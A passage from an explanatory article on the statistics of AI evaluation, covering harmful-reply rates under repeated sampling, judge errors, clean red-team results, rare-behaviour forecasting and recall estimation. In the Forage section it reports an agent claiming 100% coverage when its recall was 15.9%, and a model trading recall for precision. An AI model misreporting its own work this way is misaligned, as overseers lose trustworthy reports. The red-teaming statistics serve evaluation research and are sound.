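where B is the beta function. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 99, the average goal has a 1% chance per attempt, and the expression simplifies to *N*/(99 + *N*). At 392 attempts that is 80%, compared with 98% if every goal had exactly a 1% chance. The extrapolation is only as good as the assumed curve, especially among goals where the few attempts all failed.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect directly in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave 313 plain harmful requests to five small models that anyone can download. For each request, they took one greedy reply from each model and then sampled 10,000 more.

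| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie on the first measure and are ten points apart on the second. Which measure matters depends on the threat. The first roughly fits a single user who asks once, although most chatbots sample their replies rather than decode greedily. If an attacker has a script and no limit on requests, the second is the relevant measure.

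### Errors by the judge

Evaluators rarely read thousands of replies themselves, so a program or another language model usually serves as the judge. Let *α* now stand for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of each system's replies, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that the judge recognises 76% of the successful attacks on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes. For the second system, it recognises 90% and wrongly counts 30%. The judge's errors therefore make two equally safe systems appear to differ by 14 percentage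 points.

The choice of judge can reverse a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who scored the same attack with two judges. With a rule-based judge, the success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

An evaluator who has checked the judge against human decisions can correct for its errors by turning the formula round:

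*α* = (measured rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

For the two systems above, this gives (46 − 16)/(76 − 16) and (60 − 30)/(90 − 30), which are both 50%. The check has to cover each system and each attack method separately, and Chouldechova and colleagues find that studies rarely report this. The correction also works poorly when harm is rare. If the true rate is 0.1% and the judge recognises 90% of harmful replies but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the measured rate will be about 1.1%, and about 92% of the flagged replies will be harmless. A small error in the estimated FPR would then be larger than the true rate.

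Repeated attempts raise the chance of a false alarm as well as the chance of a real success. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless replies to a request. The 10,000-reply column in the table above is sensitive to errors of this size. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges are fallible. A person could check whether false alarms affected the results by reading the flagged replies to requests that had only one or two.

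### When no failure occurs

If the judge flags nothing, the measured rate is 0%, a figure that developers sometimes publish. The true rate can still be well above zero. If a model fails with probability *p* on each prompt, a test of *n* independent prompts comes out clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

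(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. If a model has no failures in 520 prompts, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its failure rate at 3/520, or 0.58%, and the exact calculation gives 0.57%. A failure rate of 0.57% would produce about 5,700 failures in a million uses, if those uses resembled the test prompts. A test of 2,100 prompts with no failures lowers the limit to 0.14%, or about 1,400 failures in a million uses.

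The meaning of the limit depends on what was counted. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which described a test of 328 harmful prompts. The model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of them, or 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were worse than the refusal. If one such reply was enough for a prompt to count, there were between 4 and 20 of them, and the rate per reply was between 0.24% and 1.2%. Users would want to know the rate per reply, because they receive individual replies.

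### What a clean result can prove

Kaur's paper, a July 2026 preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a company's research group, asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. It compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the model has a worrying harm rate *p*. Under the second, it has an acceptable rate, which Kaur usually sets at half of *p*. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For a clean test of *n* prompts it is

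[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]^*n*.

A ratio of 1 means the result favours neither hypothesis. With *n* = 520 and *p* = 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely would lower the probability of the worrying rate from 50% to about 44%. This is weak evidence because a model with a harm rate of 0.1% gets through a 520-prompt test without a failure 59% of the time.

Solving the formula for *n* gives the number of prompts that must all produce no failure to reduce the odds of the worrying hypothesis by a given factor.

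| Worrying harm rate | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur's figures all follow from the formula. Which column applies depends on how cautious the decision-maker is. A regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, and who starts from even odds, needs the hundredfold reduction. AdvBench's 520 prompts are too few for that, even for a harm rate of 1%, though they are enough for a tenfold reduction.

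Kaur assumes that 100,000 independent prompts is the most anyone could feasibly run. If the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean result on all of them would not halve the odds. Kaur concludes that for harms that rare, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

The arithmetic is right, but the floor depends on three choices. Requiring a hundredfold reduction instead of a halving would raise it to about 9 in 100,000. Testing a million prompts would lower it tenfold. Comparing the worrying rate with zero, instead of with half of itself, would lower it only to about 0.7 in 100,000. The floor also applies to choosing between two particular rates. A clean run of 100,000 prompts still shows, with 95% confidence, that the harm rate on such prompts is below about 3 in 100,000, which may be enough for some decisions.

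The paper's most surprising claim is that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. For 520 prompts, this happens when the worrying rate is above about 0.13%. At 1%, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure, but both results favour the safer hypothesis. A model with a 1% harm rate should produce about five failures in 520 prompts and a model with a 0.5% rate between two and three, so seeing only one favours the lower rate. A single failure counts against the model only when the worrying rate is below about 0.27%.

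Kaur extends the analysis to red-team campaigns, in which people or programs adapt their attempts as they go. Here a trial is a whole campaign, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. An expert who sends a hundred related prompts has run one trial. If such a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, a failed campaign cuts them by a factor of only 1.5. An attack success rate supplies the first percentage but not the second. (The caption to Kaur's illustrative table says that two rows differ by two orders of magnitude in the evidence they carry. By the table's own numbers, one failed campaign of the first kind carries about five times as much as one of the second.)

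All these calculations assume independent trials, but benchmark makers often write prompts in families with similar wording. A model that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the rest. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average family size and *ρ* is the correlation within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones, and the upper limit after zero failures rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. Kaur treats this correction as approximate and recommends modeling the clustering statistically for any published limit.

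Comparing two models takes more data than certifying one. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts for each model. The largest of the eight test sets in the paper has 2,100.

### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

A test with no failures discards information, because two prompts that both led to refusals may have had very different chances of leading to a harmful reply. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They use these probabilities to predict what will happen when a model receives many more prompts than anyone could test.

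Most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method uses only those. It converts each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

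If the line holds, −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in a hundred has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in a thousand has at least 10^−4. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5.

| Rarity of the prompt | Exponent | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (observed) | 6 | 0.0001% |
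| 1 in 1,000 (observed) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |

No prompt in this test came close to a 1% chance of eliciting the behaviour, but the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 prompts will exceed 1%. The method is fragile, though. If the top prompt had come out at 10^−4.5 instead of 10^−4, the last forecast would be 0.3%.

The same line gives the probability of at least one harmful reply when each prompt gets one reply. That probability can be high even if no single prompt is likely to produce a harmful reply. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing one, the probability of at least one harmful reply is 63%.

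Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using machine-written prompts that sought dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. The average error for forecasts to 10,000 prompts fell from a factor of about 140 with 100 test prompts to about 19 with 1,000.

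The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that percentage and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. The direction of the errors is more reassuring, because the method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, and underestimates are more dangerous for someone deciding whether to release a model.

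For most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because they could calculate it from the model's token probabilities with little compute. A real user could get the same information in many other wordings. In a smaller experiment, they sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and searched the replies for a keyword. The forecasts remained fairly accurate. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

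Angell and colleagues set out to estimate the probability of any harmful reply, rather than the probability of the fixed sentence. Sampling is slow when that probability is small. If it is one in 10,000, a sample of 500 replies will contain no harmful ones 95% of the time. They therefore used importance sampling, which draws replies from a copy of the model altered to give harmful replies more often. It then weights each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Suppose half of the copy's replies are harmful, and each harmful reply is 5,000 times as likely under the copy as under the original. About 250 of 500 replies will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000, so the estimate is (250 × 1/5,000)/500, or one in 10,000.

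The method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many replies. But the researchers could check it only against 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt, and they left out prompts where none of those samples was harmful. Some of their published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, far below anything the check covered. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, and they tried it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

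Researchers can check even smaller probabilities in very small models. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated how often a random input leads models with one, two and four layers to choose a particular token. The true rates were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some existing methods search for inputs that trigger the token and return an estimate of exactly zero when they find none. Treating a benchmark with no observed failures as proof of a zero failure rate is the same mistake. Parulekar and Liu's method splits the problem into stages. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance, which is easy to estimate.

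The best estimator also depended on how heavily they penalised each kind of mistake. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat the strongest alternative in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the alternative could do better because it tends to overestimate.

Every forecast of this kind assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as real prompts. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but don't test what happens when it fails. Their largest forecasts extended to about 1,000 times the scale of the test, whereas popular chatbots receive billions of prompts a day. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues warn that behaviour nobody saw in development is likely to become prominent at that scale.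 However, Angell and colleagues note that the paper's experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the number of prompts. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful reply was 1.4 in 10 million with the original wording and 1.4 in 1,000 with the worst of the 25 rewordings. A test that contained only the original wording would have understated the risk from the worst rewording by a factor of 10,000.

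They then used 30% of these 7,725 rewordings as a test set to forecast the worst case among the other 70%. If a share *F* of the test prompts has a harm probability below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds it is 1 − *F*^*n*. The forecasts were accurate, but the set they predicted was only about 2.3 times as large as the test set. If the researchers assigned rewordings to the two sets individually at random, most of the new prompts were rewordings of requests already in the test set.

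Real users also ask about things that no test covers. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. The collection records ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. Without an assumption about how test prompts relate to real ones, a test that finds no failures doesn't put an upper limit on the rate of harm in real use.

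## Recall when the full set of correct answers is unknown

An evaluator can estimate how often a model gives harmful replies by sampling its replies. Recall is harder to estimate because its denominator includes items that the model never produced. For a long answer, that denominator is the set of all correct and relevant facts. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this set "latent" because nobody can observe it. Evaluators substitute a fixed number, a reference list, the combined correct answers of several systems, a set of planted items, or an estimate that they revise as the search goes on.

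### A fixed target

Programs that check long answers usually split each answer into claims, which are short sentences that carry one piece of information. They then look for evidence for each claim in a source such as Wikipedia. If an answer makes *n* claims and the source supports *S* of them, precision is *S*/*n*. Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FACTREASONER*, use two further measures, which they credit to a 2024 paper by Wei and colleagues:

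Recall@*K* = *S*/*K*, or 1 if *S* is larger than *K*

F1@*K* = 2 × precision × Recall@*K* ÷ (precision + Recall@*K*)

Here *K* is the number of supported claims that the evaluator treats as a complete answer. Suppose model A makes 45 claims, 40 of them supported, and model B makes 130, 80 of them supported.

| Model | Precision | Recall@40 | F1@40 | Recall@100 | F1@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
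| A | 89% | 100% | 0.94 | 40% | 0.55 |
| B | 62% | 100% | 0.76 | 80% | 0.70 |

A leads at *K* = 40 and B at *K* = 100. When *K* is at least *S*, F1@*K* simplifies to 2*S*/(*n* + *K*), so A's score falls as 80/(45 + *K*) once *K* passes 40. B's score stays at 0.76 until *K* passes 80, because B has more supported claims than the target requires. The scores are equal at *K* = 60. An evaluator who thinks a complete answer contains 50 facts will prefer A, and one who thinks it contains 70 will prefer B.

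The choice of *K* therefore needs a justification, and the usual one is weak. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, point out that Wei and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims produced by a collection of models. *K* then depends on how much those models write, which may have little to do with how many claims the question needs. If newer models made twice as many claims, *K* would double, and an old answer with fewer supported claims than the original *K* would have its recall halved.

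Recall also adds little to precision when *K* is close to the average number of claims in an answer. In one of the datasets that Marinescu and colleagues used, the average biography contains 31 claims, of which human annotators found 20 supported, and *K* is 32. Its precision is 20/31, or 65%, and its Recall@32 is 20/32, or 63%. In two of their other datasets, *K* equals the average number of claims.

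Even so, Recall@*K* can show when a model has improved its precision by making fewer claims. Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, rewarding it for truthful claims but not for covering more facts. On one set of questions, its precision rose from 44% to 72%, but Recall@32 fell from 66% to 37%. The average number of supported claims, counting at most 32 per answer, fell from about 21 to 12. On a second set, where they used *K* = 64, recall hardly changed.

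Recall@*K* treats all supported claims alike. An answer about a politician could score 100% with *K* true sentences about the town where she was born, because the formula doesn't account for which facts belong in the answer.

### Reference lists

A reference list replaces the number *K* with specific facts. Jafari and colleagues build a list for each question automatically. Their program retrieves documents from a source such as Wikipedia or Google Search, uses a language model to extract short facts from them, and merges duplicates. A judge model then identifies which listed facts the answer contains. Plain recall is the fraction of listed facts that the answer contains.

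They also weight the facts by importance. A judge rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, or how central it is to the topic. Each rating *r* becomes (*r* − 1)/4, which runs from 0 to 1, and with equal weights the importance of a fact is the sum of its two converted ratings. Suppose that the list for a biography has four facts:

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
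|---|---|---|---|
| She served as president | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| She signed a peace treaty | 4 | 3 | 1.25 |
| She studied law | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| She owned a terrier | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts an answer states, divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list, which here is 4. An answer that states the presidency and the treaty has a plain recall of 50% and a weighted recall of 3.25/4, or 81%. An answer that states the law degree and the terrier also has a plain recall of 50%, but its weighted recall is 19%.

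Jafari and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on three sets of questions. The highest plain recall was 10.9% on biographies, 8.5% on a mixed set called LongForm, and 44.4% on LongFact. Models covered the few most important facts more reliably than the full list. The paper concludes that models do better on precision than on recall, but on LongFact three of the six had higher recall than precision.

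The low recall figures for biographies may reflect the reference lists as much as the models. The average list had 11.4 facts, so even the best model stated only about one of them. The instructions were to exclude general statements and extract new insights or "something unusual about the topic", which a good short biography might leave out. The retrieved documents also seem to have been incomplete. They supported at most 14% of any model's biographical claims, whereas human annotators found about 62% of the claims supported in the biographies that Marinescu and colleagues used. ChatGPT wrote those biographies, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a gap this wide suggests that the documents lacked many true facts, which therefore couldn't enter the reference lists.

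One advantage of the list over a fixed *K* is that extra claims raise recall only if they match something on it. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o-mini about 38. Gemini's recall was less than two points higher, and its precision was ten points lower.

### Questions with many acceptable answers

A list works badly when a good answer needs only some of the possible items. If someone asks which traditional dishes use a certain ingredient, two answers can name different dishes and be equally good. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) therefore use checks of the form "mention at least *N* of the following". Their benchmark, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses, and 86% of the questions involve at least one open-ended set.

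For a set of seven dishes, one essential check might require any two, and seven less important checks might each give credit for one dish. The essential check tests whether the answer names enough dishes, which doesn't require a count of all valid dishes. But it still depends on the list, so a valid dish outside the seven earns no credit, and an answer that names only two such dishes fails the essential check.

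The scoring also penalises false statements. An answer earns 1 point for each check it meets, 0.5 for each it partly meets and 0 for each it misses. If it contradicts a check, it loses 2 points and that check counts twice in the denominator. With ten equally important checks, an answer that meets six and misses four scores 6/10, or 60%. If it contradicts one of those four instead of leaving it out, it scores (6 − 2)/(9 + 2), or 36%. A GAMUT score is therefore not the share of checked facts that an answer states, even before the benchmark weights the checks by importance.

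The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. It missed 29% of the checks and contradicted 4%. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted fewer (2.6%) but missed more (39%). Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the questions and checklists, which people then revised, and it served as the judge. When Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge instead, the ranking stayed the same, so biased judging probably doesn't explain Gemini's lead. Gemini may still have gained an advantage from the drafting, because the facts it tends to find were more likely to enter the checklists.

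### Lists that people made for another purpose

Evaluators sometimes use an existing list of answers instead of building one. To test a tool that searches for scientific papers, they commonly take a published paper and check how many of its citations the tool finds. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (Sahu, Charlin and Pal, 2026) applied this method to 250 computer science papers. Ordinary keyword search found fewer than 20% of the cited papers. A system that also followed the references of the papers it had found reached more than 80% within its first 10,000 results.

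They then asked a language model to rate how relevant each cited paper was to the paper that cited it. The model rated 51% of the citations as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% and 88% for equally long lists from the two best ranking methods. If those ratings are right, a tool that returned only relevant papers could not achieve more than about 51% recall against the citation lists. Its measured precision would also fall when it returned relevant papers that weren't cited. Only 16.8% of the top 20 results from the most precise ranking method appeared in the citation lists.

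Sahu and colleagues used a single model to produce the ratings and did not check them against human ratings. The model was given only the title and abstract of each candidate paper, as were the ranking methods, so its ratings may be biased towards the kind of match those methods look for. Authors also have good reasons to cite software, standard algorithms and early work whose abstracts have little to do with their topic, so the ratings do not show that half of all citations are mistakes. Even so, a list of what authors cited is a poor substitute for a list of everything relevant.

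Favouritism explains little of the gap. About 5.1% of the human citations were to work by the authors or their direct co-authors, compared with about 2% for the best ranking methods, a difference of three percentage points in a gap of 35. The judge also rated the co-authors' papers slightly higher than the rest.

These studies also use similar labels for different measures. In the literature search study, recall at *K* is the share of the reference list that appears among a tool's first *K* results, so *K* limits the numerator. In the factuality studies by Li and colleagues and Marinescu and colleagues, *K* is the denominator. Jafari and colleagues use recall at *k* for the share of the *k* most important facts that an answer states. Raising *K* cannot lower the first score or raise the second, but the third can move either way.

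### Pooling

Pooling builds the reference list from the results of the systems being tested. *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (Otero and Parapar, 2026) describes the usual method for search engines. The organisers take the top *k* results from every participating system, merge them into a pool, and have assessors judge only the documents in that pool. They do this because a collection may hold millions of documents, too many to judge for every query. The proxy denominator for recall is the number of relevant documents in the pool.

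For a system in the pool, this denominator can be too small but never too large, so measured recall is at least as high as true recall. A system outside the pool, however, may return many unjudged documents, which evaluators usually count as irrelevant.

Suppose a pool contains 50 relevant documents for a query. A new system returns 20 results: 12 relevant documents from the pool, 6 relevant documents that no earlier system had found, and 2 irrelevant ones. Its measured precision is 12/20, or 60%, although 90% of its results are relevant. Its measured recall is 12/50, or 24%. If the system had taken part in the pooling, assessors would have judged the 6 new documents, and its recall would have been 18/56, or 32%. The penalty is largest for systems that find relevant documents that earlier systems missed, which is often what new systems are built to do.

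For example, *From Intent to Improvement* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well search systems find training data on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. The researchers had a language model write the requests and rejected the faulty ones. For each of the 200 requests in the benchmark, they merged the top 20 results from 15 search systems, which gave a pool of 24,908 pairs of a request and a dataset, or about 125 datasets per request. Two of the 15 systems are versions of their own, AgenticDS, and these came first and second on a score from 0 to 1 that rewards relevant results near the top of the ranking. A system built later could return datasets that nobody has judged.

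Evaluators can measure this penalty by deleting the documents that only one system contributed, rescoring that system and checking how far its score falls. The paper's main text reports no such test. The same penalty may affect its tests of AgenticDS with parts removed. Without the component that reviews candidate datasets, the score fell from 0.615 to 0.466. The cut-down versions are not among the 15 pooled systems, so if they returned datasets that nobody had judged, and the scoring counted those as irrelevant, part of that drop comes from the pool.

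A deeper pool finds more of the relevant documents but requires more judging. Otero and Parapar therefore had people judge the top 3 results from each system and a small language model judge the rest of the top 10. They checked whether this led to the same conclusions as full human judging about which systems differ significantly, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning chance. In one collection, the human judgments alone reached 0.73, and adding the model's judgments raised agreement to as much as 0.93. In an older collection with longer documents, adding them lowered agreement from 0.83 to at most 0.73 when the prompts contained example documents, because too many of the model's labels were wrong.

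Automatic judging can also favour systems that resemble the judge. Otero and Parapar describe a 2024 competition in which one team used a language model to judge relevance and reorder the pooled documents. The entry ranked 5th when a language model assessed the results and 28th when people did.

### Planted items

Pooling can't count an item that every system missed. Evaluators can avoid this problem by hiding items themselves and counting how many a system finds. *DRBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that research business questions, hides facts in the files of invented companies. Each file is a document or chat with a fact inserted among realistic but irrelevant text. *DRBench* also plants plausible facts that don't help to answer the question, to test whether the agent leaves them out. The benchmark has 100 tasks and 1,093 facts to find, and its recall score is the share of those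 facts that appear in the agents' reports.

The total number of relevant facts in the company files is known because the test's creators wrote the files. Each task also requires facts from a web page that human annotators chose. An agent that finds an equally useful fact on another page gets no credit for it in the recall score, so recall on the web part of the test is measured against a reference list rather than every correct answer.

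Planted flaws in software work in the same way. Suppose that the organisers of a competition plant 50 flaws in a set of programs, and that five teams' systems search for them. Together the systems find 40 of the flaws and repair 30. The best single system finds 28. All of the following percentages would be correct:

| Claim | Calculation | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found by at least one system | 40/50 | 80% |
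| Planted flaws found by the best system | 28/50 | 56% |
| Planted flaws repaired | 30/50 | 60% |
| Planted flaws repaired, among those found | 30/40 | 75% |

The denominator can also change after the event. If the organisers discover that five of the flaws nobody found could never have been triggered, and drop them, the combined recall rises from 40/50 (80%) to 40/45 (89%). News reports from before and after the correction would give different scores, although the systems found the same flaws.

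Suppose the systems also find 12 real flaws that nobody planted. Recall can't be calculated for these, because nobody knows how many real flaws the programs contained. If real flaws were as easy to find as planted ones, the 12 would be 80% of a total of about 15. But the real flaws left in widely used software are those that earlier reviewers missed, so they may be harder to find. If the systems found only 40% of them, the programs contained 30 real flaws, and 18 are still undiscovered.

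### An estimate that changes during the search

Nobody can plant items in an existing archive, and an agent collecting everything in it may have to work out the total as it goes. *Forage V2* uses the term "denominator blindness" for agents' tendency to treat what they have found as everything there is. In tests of an earlier version, a single agent that judged its own work reported 100% coverage when its recall was 15.9%.

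Forage assigns the denominator and numerator of recall to different agents. The first agent estimates the total number of records from outside evidence, such as a site map or a database's reported record count. The second collects the records. Neither has access to the other's code, because the second agent may stop early if it has access to the estimate, and the first may count only the records that the collection method can reach if it has access to that method. The first agent may revise the total after each round. With this arrangement, the earlier version of Forage reached an actual recall of 98.8%.

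In the graphics card task, the 299 records proved that the estimate of 254 was too low, but the right total was still unknown. Raising the estimate to 299 would make coverage 100% by construction, repeating the single agent's mistake. The revised estimate has to come from new evidence about what exists.

The number of candidate products ranged from 265 to 411 across the conditions of this task. A collection of 260 valid records would cover 98% of the lowest total and 63% of the highest. Some of the variation may come from disagreement about what counts as a separate product, which more searching would not resolve. Three runs of a weaker model each arrived at a total of exactly 266 after receiving notes that a stronger model had written in earlier runs. The paper suggests that the notes calibrated the estimates, but runs that share notes are not independent and could all have inherited the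 same error.

### Bounds from the cases that a system did not flag

Sometimes the evaluator knows every case a system rejected but not how many of them it should have accepted. *Bayesian Inference for Incomplete 2 × 2 Diagnostic Tables* (Antonijevic, Sitalo and Vidakovic, 2026) discusses a 2020 study of an AI system that looked for bleeding inside the skull on 620 head scans. The system flagged 122 scans, of which 105 showed bleeding, so its precision was 86%. According to the 2026 paper, the study did not report how many cases the system missed.

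The missed cases must be among the 498 unflagged scans. If there are *M* of them, recall is 105/(105 + *M*). It is 100% if *M* is 0 and 105/603, or 17%, if *M* is 498. These bounds need no assumptions, but the lower one is implausible because it would require 97% of the scans to show bleeding. An evaluator who knows from other records that at most a quarter of such scans show bleeding can raise it. A quarter of the 620 scans is 155, so *M* is at most 50 and recall is at least 105/155, or 68%.

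Calculating a lower bound on recall requires the number of rejected cases. In a 2002 study of a computer-assisted test for mouth cancer, which Antonijevic and colleagues also discuss, tissue samples confirmed 93 of 243 abnormal results. Patients with normal results had no tissue sample taken, and their number is missing from the account, so recall could be anywhere from just above zero to 100%.

For the head scans, the best remedy is to have a radiologist read a random sample of the 498 unflagged ones. If 2% of the sampled scans show bleeding, the estimated number of missed cases is 2% of 498, or about 10, and the estimated recall is 105/115, or 91%.

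| Unflagged scans checked | Missed cases found | Estimated recall | Range for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 17–100% |
| 50 | 1 | 91% | 66–99% |
| 100 | 2 | 91% | 75–98% |
| 200 | 4 | 91% | 81–96% |
| 498 | 10 | 91% | Exact |

The first row gives bounds. The next three use 95% confidence intervals for the share of unflagged scans that show bleeding, with the number of missed cases never set below the number already found. These intervals are slightly too wide because they ignore that the sample is a sizeable part of all the unflagged scans. Reading 100 scans raises the lower end of the recall range from 17% to 75%, but the sample must be random. If the radiologist reads only the scans that worried another doctor, the share with bleeding will probably be too high and the estimated recall too low.

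This method works only when the rejected group is of manageable size. Suppose a search tool returns 100 relevant documents and rejects a million others. If an assessor reads 1,000 of the rejected documents at random and finds none relevant, the rule of three implies that at most about 0.3% of the million are relevant. But 0.3% of a million is 3,000, so recall could still be as low as 100/3,100, or about 3%.

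## Estimating how many items have not been seen

Items found more than once can help show how large a hidden total is. If two independent searches of a program find mostly the same flaws, few probably remain unfound, but if the searches hardly overlap, many probably do. Pooling several systems' results doesn't use this information, because a pool contains only what at least one system found.

### Two searches of the same program

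Suppose team A finds 30 flaws in a program, team B finds 24, and 12 flaws are on both lists. Together the teams know of 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 flaws. B found 12 of A's 30, or 40%. If B also found 40% of the flaws that A missed, then B's 24 flaws are 40% of the total, which must be 60. That leaves 18 flaws that neither team found. In general,

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both.

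Statisticians call this the Lincoln–Petersen estimator. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark one catch, release it, and check what share of a later catch is marked. Planted flaws correspond to the marked fish. The estimated total is the missing denominator for recall, which comes to 50% for A and 40% for B. But the overlap is only 12, so sampling error alone gives the total a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42 to 75.

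The calculation assumes that B was as likely to find a flaw that A had missed as one that A had found. This fails when some flaws are easier to find than others:

| Flaws | In the program | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 24 | 20 | 12 |
| Hard | 60 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 24 | 12 |

The bottom row has the same counts as before, so the estimate is still 60, but this program has 100 flaws. When both teams find the same easy flaws, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high if the teams divide the program between them, or if nobody notices that two reports describe the same flaw. Failing to match 4 of the 12 shared flaws would raise the estimate from 60 to 90.

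Results from AI systems that search for software flaws show how large the underestimate can be. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 combinations of a model and its supporting software twice each on one production codebase. The most productive combination, which used the model GLM-5.3, found an average of 121 confirmed security flaws per run and 160 different flaws over both runs. The two runs therefore shared 242 − 160 = 82 flaws, which gives an estimated total of at most 121 × 121/82, or 179, but the 24 combinations together found 265.

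Two runs of one model tend to miss the same flaws, so their overlap mostly reflects what that model can find. The 265 is probably too low as well, since 38 of those flaws were found by only one model.

### A restaurant census with a second list

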